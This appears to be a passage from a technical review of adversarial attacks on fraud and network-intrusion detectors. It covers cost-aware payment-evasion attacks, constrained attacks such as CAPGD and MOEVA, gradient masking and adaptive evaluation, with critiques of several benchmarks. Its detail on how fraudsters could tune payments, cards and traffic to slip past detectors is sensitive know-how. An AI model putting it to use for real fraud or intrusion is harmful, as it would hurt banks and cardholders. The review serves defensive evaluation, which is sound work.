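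Melo and colleagues' attack changes the raw details of a payment, then updates the columns that depend on them. It calculates simple sums and ratios exactly. When it changes a payment's time, it estimates the new history columns because recalculating them would take too long.

One test of the method used a LightGBM detector with about 250 features designed by experts. The data included 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The detector caught 58% of frauds when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine payments.

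Instead of measuring changes with L∞ or L2, they gave each kind of change a cost based on interviews with fraud experts. The costs add up to a maximum of 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

A random search with 500 tries per fraud succeeded on about 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the budget. Success rose sharply once the budget allowed a new card, because a new card has no suspicious history. A greedy search, which repeatedly made the single change that lowered the risk score most, did better at nearly every budget.

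Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks, but it lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. Training and testing used the same kinds of changes to payments, so a fraudster who found a different kind might still get through.

### Learning from approvals and declines

In *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues argue that existing attacks assume the attacker knows too much. The Boundary Attack needs the complete record, including history columns that a card thief can't see. Training a surrogate model usually requires labelled payments. Earlier attacks designed for bank fraud assumed the criminal had installed malware on the victim's device and could read past transactions.

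These attacks also use queries only for practice, but a fraudster's queries are real payments that can use up cards. The fraudster has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that already work.

The FRAUD-RLA attack learns this balance through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more reward. It divides the columns into those the fraudster can control, those they know but can't change, and those they can't see. A small neural network generates values for the controllable columns. The program receives a reward of 1 if the detector approves the payment and 0 otherwise. It then updates the network and tries another payment.

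Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated payments and the European credit-card dataset. Each target combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that blocked extreme values. The researchers compared the attack with mimicry, which copies the statistical pattern of genuine payments and so needs a sample of them.

The table gives average success rates over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts. "History hidden" means the attacker could neither see nor control the customer and terminal columns. The European columns have no clear meaning, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones to hide or fix.

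| Detector and data | Limits on the attacker | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, simulated | History hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, simulated | History hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Random forest, European | 50% of columns hidden, 25% fixed | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
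| Neural network, European | 50% of columns hidden, 25% fixed | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The attack was very effective against the neural networks. When the payment history was hidden, which is the most realistic of the simulated settings, its success rate against the random forest was 28% after 4,000 attempts. This is a small gain, because that forest already missed 18% of unaltered frauds.

Lunghi and colleagues also disagree with Cartella and colleagues about whether an altered payment must look normal to people. Investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious, so a fraudster who gets past the automatic checks doesn't need to fool a person. Cartella and colleagues' own production test fits this view, because the six accepted transactions never reached a reviewer. A custom norm like theirs matters more for transactions that the model sends to a person instead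 of accepting or blocking automatically.

FRAUD-RLA also favors the attacker by assuming that the fraudster gets an immediate answer to every payment and can make thousands of payments without the pace raising an alarm. Its tests left out categorical columns. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say the attack isn't an immediate threat to real systems.

### Counting money instead of records

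A success rate gives a payment of 2,000 dollars the same weight as one of 2 dollars. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, instead measure an attack's utility:

utility = gain − cost.

For the IEEE-CIS payments, the attacker's gain is the transaction amount. The estimated cost is $0.10 for changing the device type, $0.20 for changing the email domain and $20 for obtaining a different type of card. Costs like these can apply to changes between categories, whereas an L∞ or L2 distance between an Android phone and an iPhone has no obvious meaning.

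The attack repeatedly makes the single-field change that moves the model's score most per dollar. Against TabNet, a neural network for tables, it succeeded on nearly every record and made an average profit of about $125 per success. With a $10 spending limit, its average success rate across TabNet, XGBoost and logistic regression was 45%. That limit ruled out a new card, so each of those evasions cost at most $0.30.

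A model that used none of the three fields would be immune to this attack, but removing them lowered average accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%.

Measuring the attacker's profit can also change which defence looks best. Kireev and colleagues used home-loan applications to train models against an attacker with a fixed spending limit. The training gave little protection against an attacker who would spend more on a larger loan, and some versions of it increased that attacker's profit.

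Their average profit includes only successful attacks, and their search can query the model's score thousands of times for free. This suits an auditor, but a fraudster also pays for failures. A fuller measure for payments would be:

net value = money from accepted payments − cost of lost cards − other costs.

Suppose a fraudster attempts 100 payments and loses a 20-dollar card with each decline. If they reduce every payment to 10 dollars and 90 pass, they make 900 dollars and lose 200 dollars' worth of cards, netting 700 dollars. If they keep every payment at 200 dollars and only 30 pass, they make 6,000 dollars and lose 1,400 dollars' worth of cards, netting 4,600 dollars, more than six times as much with a third of the success rate.

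In the FRAUD-RLA tests, 4,000 attempts against the random forest with hidden history produced about 1,120 approvals and 2,880 declines. If every decline cost the fraudster a card at the same price, each approved payment would require about 51 dollars in lost cards, compared with about 0.62 dollars against the neural network. The forest could therefore make small frauds unprofitable even though it approved more than a quarter of the attempts.

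Queries can cost a fraudster more than the payment is worth. If HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to alter one payment, and one query in ten lost the fraudster a stolen card worth 20 dollars, the search would cost 2,000 dollars. Testers should therefore report the value of the accepted payments and the number of declines and queries alongside the success rate, so that a bank can apply its own estimate of what a stolen card costs.

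## Could the altered records exist as real traffic or transactions?

Many of the altered records could not exist as real traffic or transactions. FGSM, C&W and ZOO change a row of numbers, and their formulas don't require the new row to describe a possible connection or payment. Tests that ignore this can underestimate a detector by counting impossible records as successful attacks. They can also overestimate it, because the search may end at impossible records and miss possible ones that would also have evaded the detector.

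### From the row back to the traffic

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the rows given to the model, from the problem space, which contains the real objects behind them, such as packets, payments or computer programs. A feature mapping turns each object into a row.

An attacker can easily turn an altered row of features back into an image, because each feature is a pixel the attacker can set. This is harder with flow records, because many different sequences of packets produce the same row, and some rows match no possible sequence. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

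An intruder changes the traffic, and the record is then computed from it. Sending extra packets raises the packet count, but it also adds bytes, shifts the mean packet size and may lengthen the flow. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. They may push the record towards "normal" or back towards "attack". If C&W leaves a record just past the boundary, even a small change towards "attack" can get it detected again.

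The same paper sets four conditions for a real attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the change. An intruder can add packets to their own traffic but can't delete the victim's replies.
- The object must still do its job, so an altered scan must still find open ports.
- It must look genuine to anyone who inspects it.
- The change must survive any automatic cleaning of the data before the model reads it.

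Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack can exist only if some row that obeys the rules fools the model, so if a complete search of the permitted rows finds none, no real attack exists within those limits. Finding such a row guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted row, as they can with pixels. A successful attack on a table therefore shows that a real attack may exist, but someone still has to build it. Pierazzi and colleagues did this for Android malware by inserting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app and evaded a well-known detector.

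### What the rules look like

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) divides the rules for a row into value limits, value types, links between columns, and columns that the attacker can't change. The table lists the rule on categories separately because the image attacks break it so often.

| Rule | Example | A row that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A payment is more than zero | −5 euros |
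| Whole numbers | A flow has a whole number of packets | 2.5 packets |
| One category at a time | A card has one brand | 0.9 Visa, 0.1 Mastercard |
| Links between columns | Open accounts can't exceed total accounts | 12 open accounts out of 10 |
| Fields beyond the attacker's reach | A credit bureau keeps the borrower's history | A late payment disappears |

Links between columns are the hardest to repair by rounding or clipping. A loan with equal monthly payments has an instalment of

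amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, this gives 332.14. Suppose an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 and changes nothing else. Each value is reasonable by itself, but the row is false, because a loan of 9,000 on those terms has an instalment of 298.93. FGSM would usually change all the columns, but it moves each by a fixed step, so the formula would hold only by coincidence.

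The fields in flow records are similarly linked. A flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If an attack lowers the packet count to 8, either the mean must rise to 625 bytes or the byte count must fall to 4,000. Lowering the count to 3 while keeping all 5,000 bytes would require a mean of 1,667 bytes, above the 1,500-byte maximum that Simonetto and colleagues use for network packets.

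Real datasets can have many such rules. In a version of CTU-13, a collection of normal traffic and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), Simonetto and colleagues count 756 columns and 360 rules. The attacker can change only 432 of the columns.

### A rule can hinder or help

FGSM with ε = 0.1 got the hostile record past the toy detector by changing all three features. Suppose the record describes a scan, and the intruder can't reduce the share of failed connections because it depends on which ports the victim has closed. The other two changes lower the log-odds by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, so the detector still flags the record. A test that let FGSM change all three features would therefore overstate the danger.

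A link between columns can have the opposite effect. If the intruder adds delays but sends the same number of packets, the packet rate falls as the duration rises. The hostile record has a rate of 0.5 and a duration of 0.4. Assuming that both scales start at zero, the product of the two stays at 0.2. Raising the duration to 0.55 lowers the rate to about 0.364, and the log-odds become

2 × 0.364 − 0.55 + 3 × 0.6 − 2 ≈ −0.02.

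The record passes after a change of 0.15 in duration. A tester who ignored the rule and treated duration as independent would have understated the danger, calculating that the intruder had to double the duration from 0.4 to 0.8.

### How an attack can follow the rules

One approach is to build the rules into a gradient attack. Simonetto and colleagues' Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule. The penalty is zero when a row satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the breach. For the false loan above, the penalty could be the difference between the two instalments, 33.21. The attack looks for changes that fool the model without incurring penalties.

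CAPGD also repairs the row after every step by overwriting any column that must equal a formula with the formula's result. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, and halves its step size when progress stalls. On loans from Lending Club, an American lender, it cut one neural network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. An earlier constrained version of PGD, without these improvements, left the accuracy at 68.3%.

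Gradients are less useful when altered records must satisfy many rules. On the botnet flows, CAPGD, a gradient attack, had no effect on any of five neural networks. MOEVA, a genetic search, reduced the accuracy of one of them, TabNet, from 96.1% to zero.

MOEVA scores each altered copy of a record on whether it fools the model, how far it is from the original and how badly it breaks the rules. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), which introduced MOEVA, explains that starting from the original record helps because that record already satisfies every rule. New copies inherit values from earlier ones, so they tend to stay valid too.

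MOEVA defeated more of the five networks when it searched for longer. After 100 generations, four networks still had some accuracy on botnet flows. After 1,000 generations, two of those four had fallen to zero, while the other two withstood the attack.

Simonetto and colleagues' Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then uses MOEVA only on the records that CAPGD couldn't alter successfully. It is up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same combination to test pretrained models for tabular data.

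*CaFA* describes a system that learns rules from the data. Its gradient attack rounds values in whole-number columns and picks one category at each step. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy logical conditions, then changes as few columns as it can so that the row obeys the learned rules.

Rules that apply to all traffic may still not be enough. Vitorino (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In the example, the gaps between packets last from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that is silent for more than 30 seconds. Three altered records might all fool a detector:

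| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | The attack still works |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | The server closes the connection |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No such flow can exist |

The flow with a 32-second gap is valid traffic, but it no longer achieves the intruder's goal. Vitorino therefore requires an altered flow to be both valid for the network and coherent with its type of attack.

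*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduced the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM), which is designed to meet both requirements. For each type of attack, it stores the range of each numerical column and the combinations of categories that occur. It then changes records within those ranges and combinations. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) applied A2PM only to hostile flows, with up to 30 attempts to get each flow misclassified.

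### From 3.7 successes to 2,832

A tester can also run an ordinary attack and discard the impossible records afterwards. *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, compares this shortcut with enforcing the rules during the attack.

The benchmark covers the European card payments, IEEE-CIS, Lending Club loans and Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments. It uses a tenth of each dataset and keeps a fifth of that sample for testing. The main experiment used ten steps of CAPGD to attack a small neural network, but its basic version had the attack's rule-following parts switched off. The L∞ budget was 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical columns.

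FraudBench ran the attack in four ways:

- with no rules
- with no rules, then a filter that removed impossible records
- with a repair after every step, which recalculated the instalment on loans or restored a single category on payments
- with the same repair and a mask that froze columns the attacker couldn't change.

The table shows how many altered records both changed the model's prediction and passed all the validity checks, averaged over three runs.

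| Dataset | Filter afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and frozen columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The Lending Club test set had about 26,800 loans. A tester using the filter would have found a valid success on roughly one loan in 7,000. With the rules and the attacker's limits enforced, the same budget produced a valid success on more than a tenth of the loans. The unrestricted attack often fooled the model, but about 99.9% of its successes broke a rule. The low success rate after filtering therefore reflected how rarely the attack produced valid loans, and it doesn't show that the model was robust.

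Freezing columns raised the number of valid successes from 2,071 to 2,832, even though it gave the attacker fewer options. The total number of successes, valid or not, was about 2,830 both times. Without freezing, about a quarter of them still broke other rules, because the repair fixed only the instalment. Freezing columns such as the borrower's account history probably kept those rules intact, and the attacker could still fool the model by changing the remaining columns.

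The result was the reverse on IEEE-CIS, where valid successes fell from 93.7 to 4.3 once the attacker could no longer change the payment company's internal columns. The model's average precision under attack was 0.412, close to its 0.433 on unaltered payments. *FraudBench* attributes the difference between the datasets to whether the model relies on columns that the attacker controls.

The 4.3 figure may still understate what a fraudster could do. FraudBench stores categories as columns of 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.1, the current category can fall only to 0.9 and another can rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category, and the attack can never switch to a different device or email provider. Kireev and colleagues' attack, which could make such switches, often succeeded on IEEE-CIS payments even with a spending limit of 10 dollars. The two tests used different models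 and columns, but a single numerical budget doesn't suit both amounts and categories.

The counts also include every record whose prediction changed in either direction, so some of the 2,832 loans may be good ones that the attack made look bad, which no borrower would want.

### Which model looks safest?

FraudBench also ran Square, a score-based random search attack, on three types of model. The filter reversed the models' ranking on IEEE-CIS. The table shows average precision under attack, so higher is better.

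| Model | No rules | Filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

A bank would choose the neural network if it ignored the rules and XGBoost if it used the filter. However, the filtered scores may be a poor measure of robustness. The neural network's 0.432 is almost exactly its score on unaltered payments. Under CAPGD, its filtered score equalled its score on unaltered payments even though no altered record had passed the filter. The calculation therefore seems to replace each altered record that the filter rejects with the original. If so, the ranking in the right-hand column mostly reflects how well the models detect ordinary fraud.

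Neither column shows which model would best resist an attacker who follows the rules. FraudBench didn't run Square with the rules enforced during the search, and CAPGD needs gradients that XGBoost doesn't provide.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. For models with ordinary training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to attacks that followed them. They conclude that testing with attacks that ignore the rules overestimates robustness and can lead testers to choose a worse model.

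Scores on unaltered data also failed to predict scores under attack. Five ordinary networks scored between 95% and 98% on unaltered botnet flows. Under CAA, two of them still scored 95.3%, the same as before, while TabNet fell to zero. The ranking under attack also changed with the data. The RLN network scored 94.1% on botnet flows but zero on Lending Club loans, where the STG network scored 53.6%. Simonetto and colleagues tested no tree ensembles, so these results don't show whether a bank should prefer XGBoost.

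### Is XGBoost robust at 0.774 or broken at 0.002?

On the European card payments, XGBoost's average precision was 0.774 under Square but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predicted labels. A random ranking would score about 0.0017, so the model did little better than chance under HopSkipJump.

The two figures probably measure different things. Square could change each column by at most 0.1, and it changed fewer than one prediction per run on average, so few of these payments seem to lie that close to the model's decision boundary. FraudBench gives no limit for HopSkipJump, which starts from a record the model already misclassifies. If there was no limit, even a very large change would count as a success.

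On the other datasets with results for both attacks, the scores were much closer. XGBoost scored 0.037 under Square and 0.060 under HopSkipJump on IEEE-CIS, and 0.179 and 0.185 on Lending Club. The large gap therefore appears only in the card payments, where the evidence is also weakest. Two percent of that dataset (a fifth of a tenth) contains only about ten frauds, and the 0.774 had a standard deviation of 0.223 between runs.

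A tester could compare the attacks fairly by counting only the HopSkipJump records in which no column changed by more than 0.1. Validity checks wouldn't help, because V1 to V28 are mixtures of hidden fields and FraudBench has no rules for them.

### One detector, several robustness scores

The same problems appear in intrusion detection. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a testing tool that lowers an attack's score when its records are unrealistic. They tested it on CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that was 99.7% accurate on network flows using only four fields: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state.

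AURORA measures how far an attack typically moves a record. In this test, an attack's results counted in full if it moved records by up to about 4 units. HopSkipJump without rules moved them by about 147 units, and in one case raised a yes-or-no column to 247,739. AURORA therefore gave these results about one seven-hundredth of their normal weight.

The constrained versions in the table are made after the attack has finished, by rounding whole-number fields and restoring each categorical field to a single category. The "Predictions changed" column covers 1,000 flows, and the last column covers the 737 that the attacks were meant to get classified as normal.

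| Attack | Predictions changed | After AURORA's discount | Hostile flows labelled normal, before discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no rules | 81.8% | 0.12% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack, no rules | 68.8% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 9.4% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% | 84.5% |

ZOO changed no predictions with its default settings, which is unsurprising on a tree ensemble. Among the attacks whose altered records followed the rules, A2PM was the most effective, and it took less than 0.2 seconds for all 1,000 flows.

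AURORA also gives each model a robustness score out of 100, based on the discounted success rates and the loss of accuracy. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 73 against the attacks without rules but 13 against those with rules. Silva and colleagues warn that someone using unsuitable attacks could mistake this model for a robust one.

Much of that gap comes from how the attacks were grouped. A2PM appears only in the group with rules, and without it that group's worst-case score would be about 55 by the same formula. The discount for impossible records matters even more. If AURORA had counted them in full, the attacks without rules would have given a score of about 12. The same attacks can therefore make the same model look very weak or fairly robust, depending on how the tester treats impossible records. A high score after the discount means only that the attacks produced little usable evidence.

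AURORA's checks are also fairly loose, covering whole numbers and categories but not links between columns. Silva and colleagues allowed A2PM to change the protocol and connection state, and they didn't replay the altered flows on a network. Some of A2PM's successes may therefore be flows that could exist but would no longer carry out the attack, like the Slowloris connection with a 32-second gap.

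### How good are the rules?

The result of a constrained attack depends on how strict the rules are. The tester will count impossible records as successes if the rules are too loose, and reject records that an attacker could produce if they are too strict.

*CaFA* measures both errors on a table of bank customers. It alters genuine records to break known rules, such as the rule that a customer the bank has never contacted can't have a result from an earlier campaign. It then counts how many genuine records each set of learned rules accepts and how many rule-breaking records it rejects.

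| Learned rules | Genuine records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The largest set caught every broken record but rejected most real customers. CaFA used the set of 5,000, which still missed a quarter of the broken records.

The researchers also tried to build real pages that matched the altered rows, by hand-editing the web addresses and code of 11 phishing pages that their neural network had caught. With the best versions of the attack, about 55% of the pages evaded the detector while looking the same to a visitor. Adding the learned rules didn't improve on a version that changed as few columns as possible. The rules had missed subtle links, such as how the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink on a page depend on one another.

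## Does a detector that passes these tests resist stronger attacks?

A detector that passes these tests often fails against stronger attacks. It may stop FGSM because it is robust, or because its defence leaves FGSM without a usable gradient. To find out which, researchers design attacks against that specific defence, and most of the defences they have tested this way have failed.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

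Suppose an engineer tries to protect the toy detector by rounding each feature to the nearest 0.1 before the model reads it. The hostile record (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) needs no rounding, so its log-odds stay at 0.4. But any tiny change to a feature rounds back to the original value, so the score's slope is zero for every feature. FGSM therefore leaves the record unchanged at every ε, and its success rate is 0%.

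The rounding makes the detector easier to evade. If an attacker changes each feature by 0.06 in the right direction, the record becomes (0.44, 0.46, 0.54), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Its log-odds are then −0.2, and it passes. Without rounding, the attacker would have to change each feature by more than 0.067.

This is gradient masking: the model has no gradients that help an attacker, but adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it:

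- Rounding, other steps without a slope, or numerical errors can make the gradient wrong or missing.
- Random changes to the input or the model can make the gradient different each time.
- A very long chain of calculations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

Defensive distillation hid its gradients through numerical errors, and decision trees have flat scores even without a defence. Training on FGSM examples can also cause gradient masking, because a network can learn slopes near each record that point the attacker in an unhelpful direction. Carlini and colleagues note that many defences stop FGSM almost perfectly, and advise against using it as the only attack.

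### Attacks designed around a defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against the rounding detector, the attacker can run the model as usual but ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient. This gives the original gradient, (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20), and an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 then gets the record past the detector. Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Against defences that use randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws.

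"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that attacks use. The paper's new attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh to 55%. Of the other two, the adversarial training method from Mądry's team kept 47% accuracy, and a related method kept 15% against attacks limited to smaller changes to the input.

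Researchers then began testing their own defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share using adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences using known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the papers that proposed the defences. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

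### AutoAttack as a minimum test

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which automates part of the work. It combines two versions of APGD with Square and FAB, where FAB is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and continues from the best point so far. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

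AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of 48 of 49 image models below what their original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

The models also show why testing with one attack isn't enough. One model kept 89.5% accuracy under the first version of APGD but 0% under the second, which differs only in its loss function and its choice of target labels. Another model used k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately disrupts gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer. Its accuracy was 79.3% under FAB, the same as on unaltered images, but 32.3% under the more effective version of APGD and 20.4% under Square, which doesn't use gradients.

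AutoAttack needs changes before it can test most of the detectors discussed here. Its second version of APGD uses a loss that divides the gap between two logits by a quantity that includes the third-largest logit, so that multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss. A detector that chooses between "attack" and "normal" has no third logit, but the C&W loss is a reasonable substitute. Across 43 image models, APGD reduced average accuracy to 49.5% with the C&W loss, compared with 48.5% with the three-logit loss and 54.0% with the usual training loss. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, only Square would work on a tree ensemble, because the other three need gradients.

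Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' warning. AutoAttack can expose a weak defence, but a defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

### What adversarial training does

Adversarial training is the main defence to have held up under adaptive attacks. It minimises the average worst-case loss, the quantity L from Uesato and colleagues, rather than the average loss on unaltered records, as ordinary training does. Mądry's team used PGD to estimate the worst-case loss. In each round, PGD alters the records and the model learns to label the altered versions correctly.

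On the toy detector, training might raise the bias from −2 to −1.7, which would put the hostile record's log-odds at 0.7. An L∞ change of 0.1 can lower them by at most 0.6, so the detector would flag every version of the record within that limit. But the log-odds of a normal connection at (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) would rise from −0.2 to 0.1, so a connection that used to pass would cause a false alarm.

This loss of accuracy on unaltered data is one of three limits that *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes. The other two are that adversarial training works less well as models get larger, and that protection against one kind of change doesn't carry over to others.

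The attack used in training also has to be strong. If it often fails to find adversarial examples, the model doesn't learn to resist them. Many of the papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined combined a new defence with adversarial training, and the combination was often less robust than adversarial training alone. Similarly, Alatawi's retrained detectors stopped nearly all FGSM records but far fewer ZOO records.

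### Does training on impossible records help?

FGSM and PGD can produce thousands of training records quickly, but many of them could never exist. Realistic attacks are slower and harder to build. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested whether the unrealistic records can replace realistic ones in text classification, botnet detection and malware classification, and found that they can, but only under specific conditions.

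One likely reason they sometimes fall short is that real attackers may make large changes to a few features. A detector that resists every change within a budget also resists the realistic ones within it, but it may not resist larger ones. The intruder who added delays without sending more packets got past the original toy detector by raising the duration from 0.4 to 0.55. With the bias at −1.7, the intruder has to raise it to about 0.7, which lowers the packet rate to 0.286 and the log-odds to −0.03. The training roughly doubles the delay the intruder has to add but doesn't stop the evasion.

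### An accuracy of 84.5% with nothing detected

*SHIELD-IDS* proposes a three-layer defence. An anomaly detector first rejects unusual records. A filter then replaces each remaining value with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the row, and six classifiers vote on the result. Median filters suit images better than tables. In the toy record, for example, the filter would change the duration from 0.4 to 0.5 because of the packet rate and failed connections on either side.

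The study used FGSM against a neural network and ZOO against a random forest, then passed the altered records through the defence. Neither attack targeted the full system, and the study leaves adaptive attacks to future work. The results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

On CICIDS2017, the defended ensemble was 84.5% accurate under attack, compared with 72.0% for the undefended neural network, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. *SHIELD-IDS* gives the gain as 17.4 percentage points, but 17.4% is the relative increase (12.5 / 72.0).

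The undefended support vector machine did better than both, at 86.5%. Its other scores suggest why. Suppose 86.5% of the records belong to one class and a detector gives every record that label. Its precision is 0.865 for the common class and zero for the rare one. If the average weights each class by its size, overall precision is

0.865 × 0.865 = 0.7482.

The F1 score for the common class is 2 × 0.865 / 1.865 ≈ 0.928, and the weighted average is 0.865 × 0.928 ≈ 0.8024. The support vector machine's reported precision and F1 are exactly 0.7482 and 0.8024.

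All seven rows of results are consistent with a test set of 200 records, with 173 in one class and 27 in the other. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and F1.

| Detector | Accuracy | Common class correct (of 173) | Rare class correct (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72.0% | 133 | 11 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 153 | 6 |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% | 162 | 2 |
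| Voting only | 83.0% | 165 | 1 |
| Full defence | 84.5% | 169 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 172 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 173 | 0 |

Accuracy rises down the table as the detectors recognise fewer of the rare records, and the full defence recognises none. *SHIELD-IDS* doesn't say whether the common class is normal or hostile traffic, but in either case the full defence couldn't tell the two apart. If the common class is normal traffic, it missed all 27 hostile flows and raised four false alarms. If the common class is hostile traffic, it flagged 169 of the 173 hostile flows, but also all 27 normal ones.

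Balanced accuracy would have exposed the problem, as it is 0.59 for the undefended neural network, 0.50 for the support vector machine and 0.49 for the full defence. Testers should also report how many hostile records the detector catches and how many normal ones it stops, and compare its accuracy with that of a detector that always gives the most common label.

### Choosing a defence for each record

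In *SAGE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to choose one of ten defences for each flow. They trained it on nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD and ZOO, at ε = 0.1, and their main test used the same attacks at other values of ε. They generated all the altered flows in advance and don't describe any attack on the selector itself. An attacker who knew about the selector could look for changes that send a hostile flow to a weak defence.

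The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 201% in F1 over the best single defence, comes from one of four datasets, WUSTL-IIoT, and almost entirely from one attack. Under DeepFool, the F1 score rose from 2.13 to 40.47 out of 100. That is an increase of 1,800%, which adds 200 percentage points to the average improvement over nine attacks. Under five of the other attacks, the selector did worse than the single defence. The average F1 score rose only from 59.49 to 61.43.

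Chen, Gungor and colleagues also left some attacks out of training, which is a better test of how the selector handles new ones. The table shows the F1 scores of the selector and a detector with no defence on each omitted attack.

| Attack and dataset | Attack included in training | Attack left out | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, WUSTL-IIoT | 36.24 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| CaFA, Edge-IIoTset | 70.51 | 31.13 | 29.97 |

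In both cases the benefit disappeared. When three attacks were missing, the average over all nine fell much less, by 1.2 to 5.5 points depending on the dataset, because the selector had already seen the other six. BIM and PGD also gave identical scores on every dataset, so including both effectively counted one attack twice. Carlini and colleagues warn against padding a test with near-identical attacks and give these two as an example.

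### When PGD does worse than FGSM

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) supplement adversarial training with a penalty for each layer of the network whose internal values shift under attack. Their test is white-box, meaning the attacker has the network's parameters, but they leave new adaptive attacks to future work. The table shows accuracy on UNSW-NB15 with ε = 0.3 on standardised columns.

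| Network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Transfer from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| With layer penalties | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

The new method scores best, but it still classifies fewer than a third of the flows correctly under FGSM. With only two labels, always choosing the more common one would be correct at least 50% of the time.

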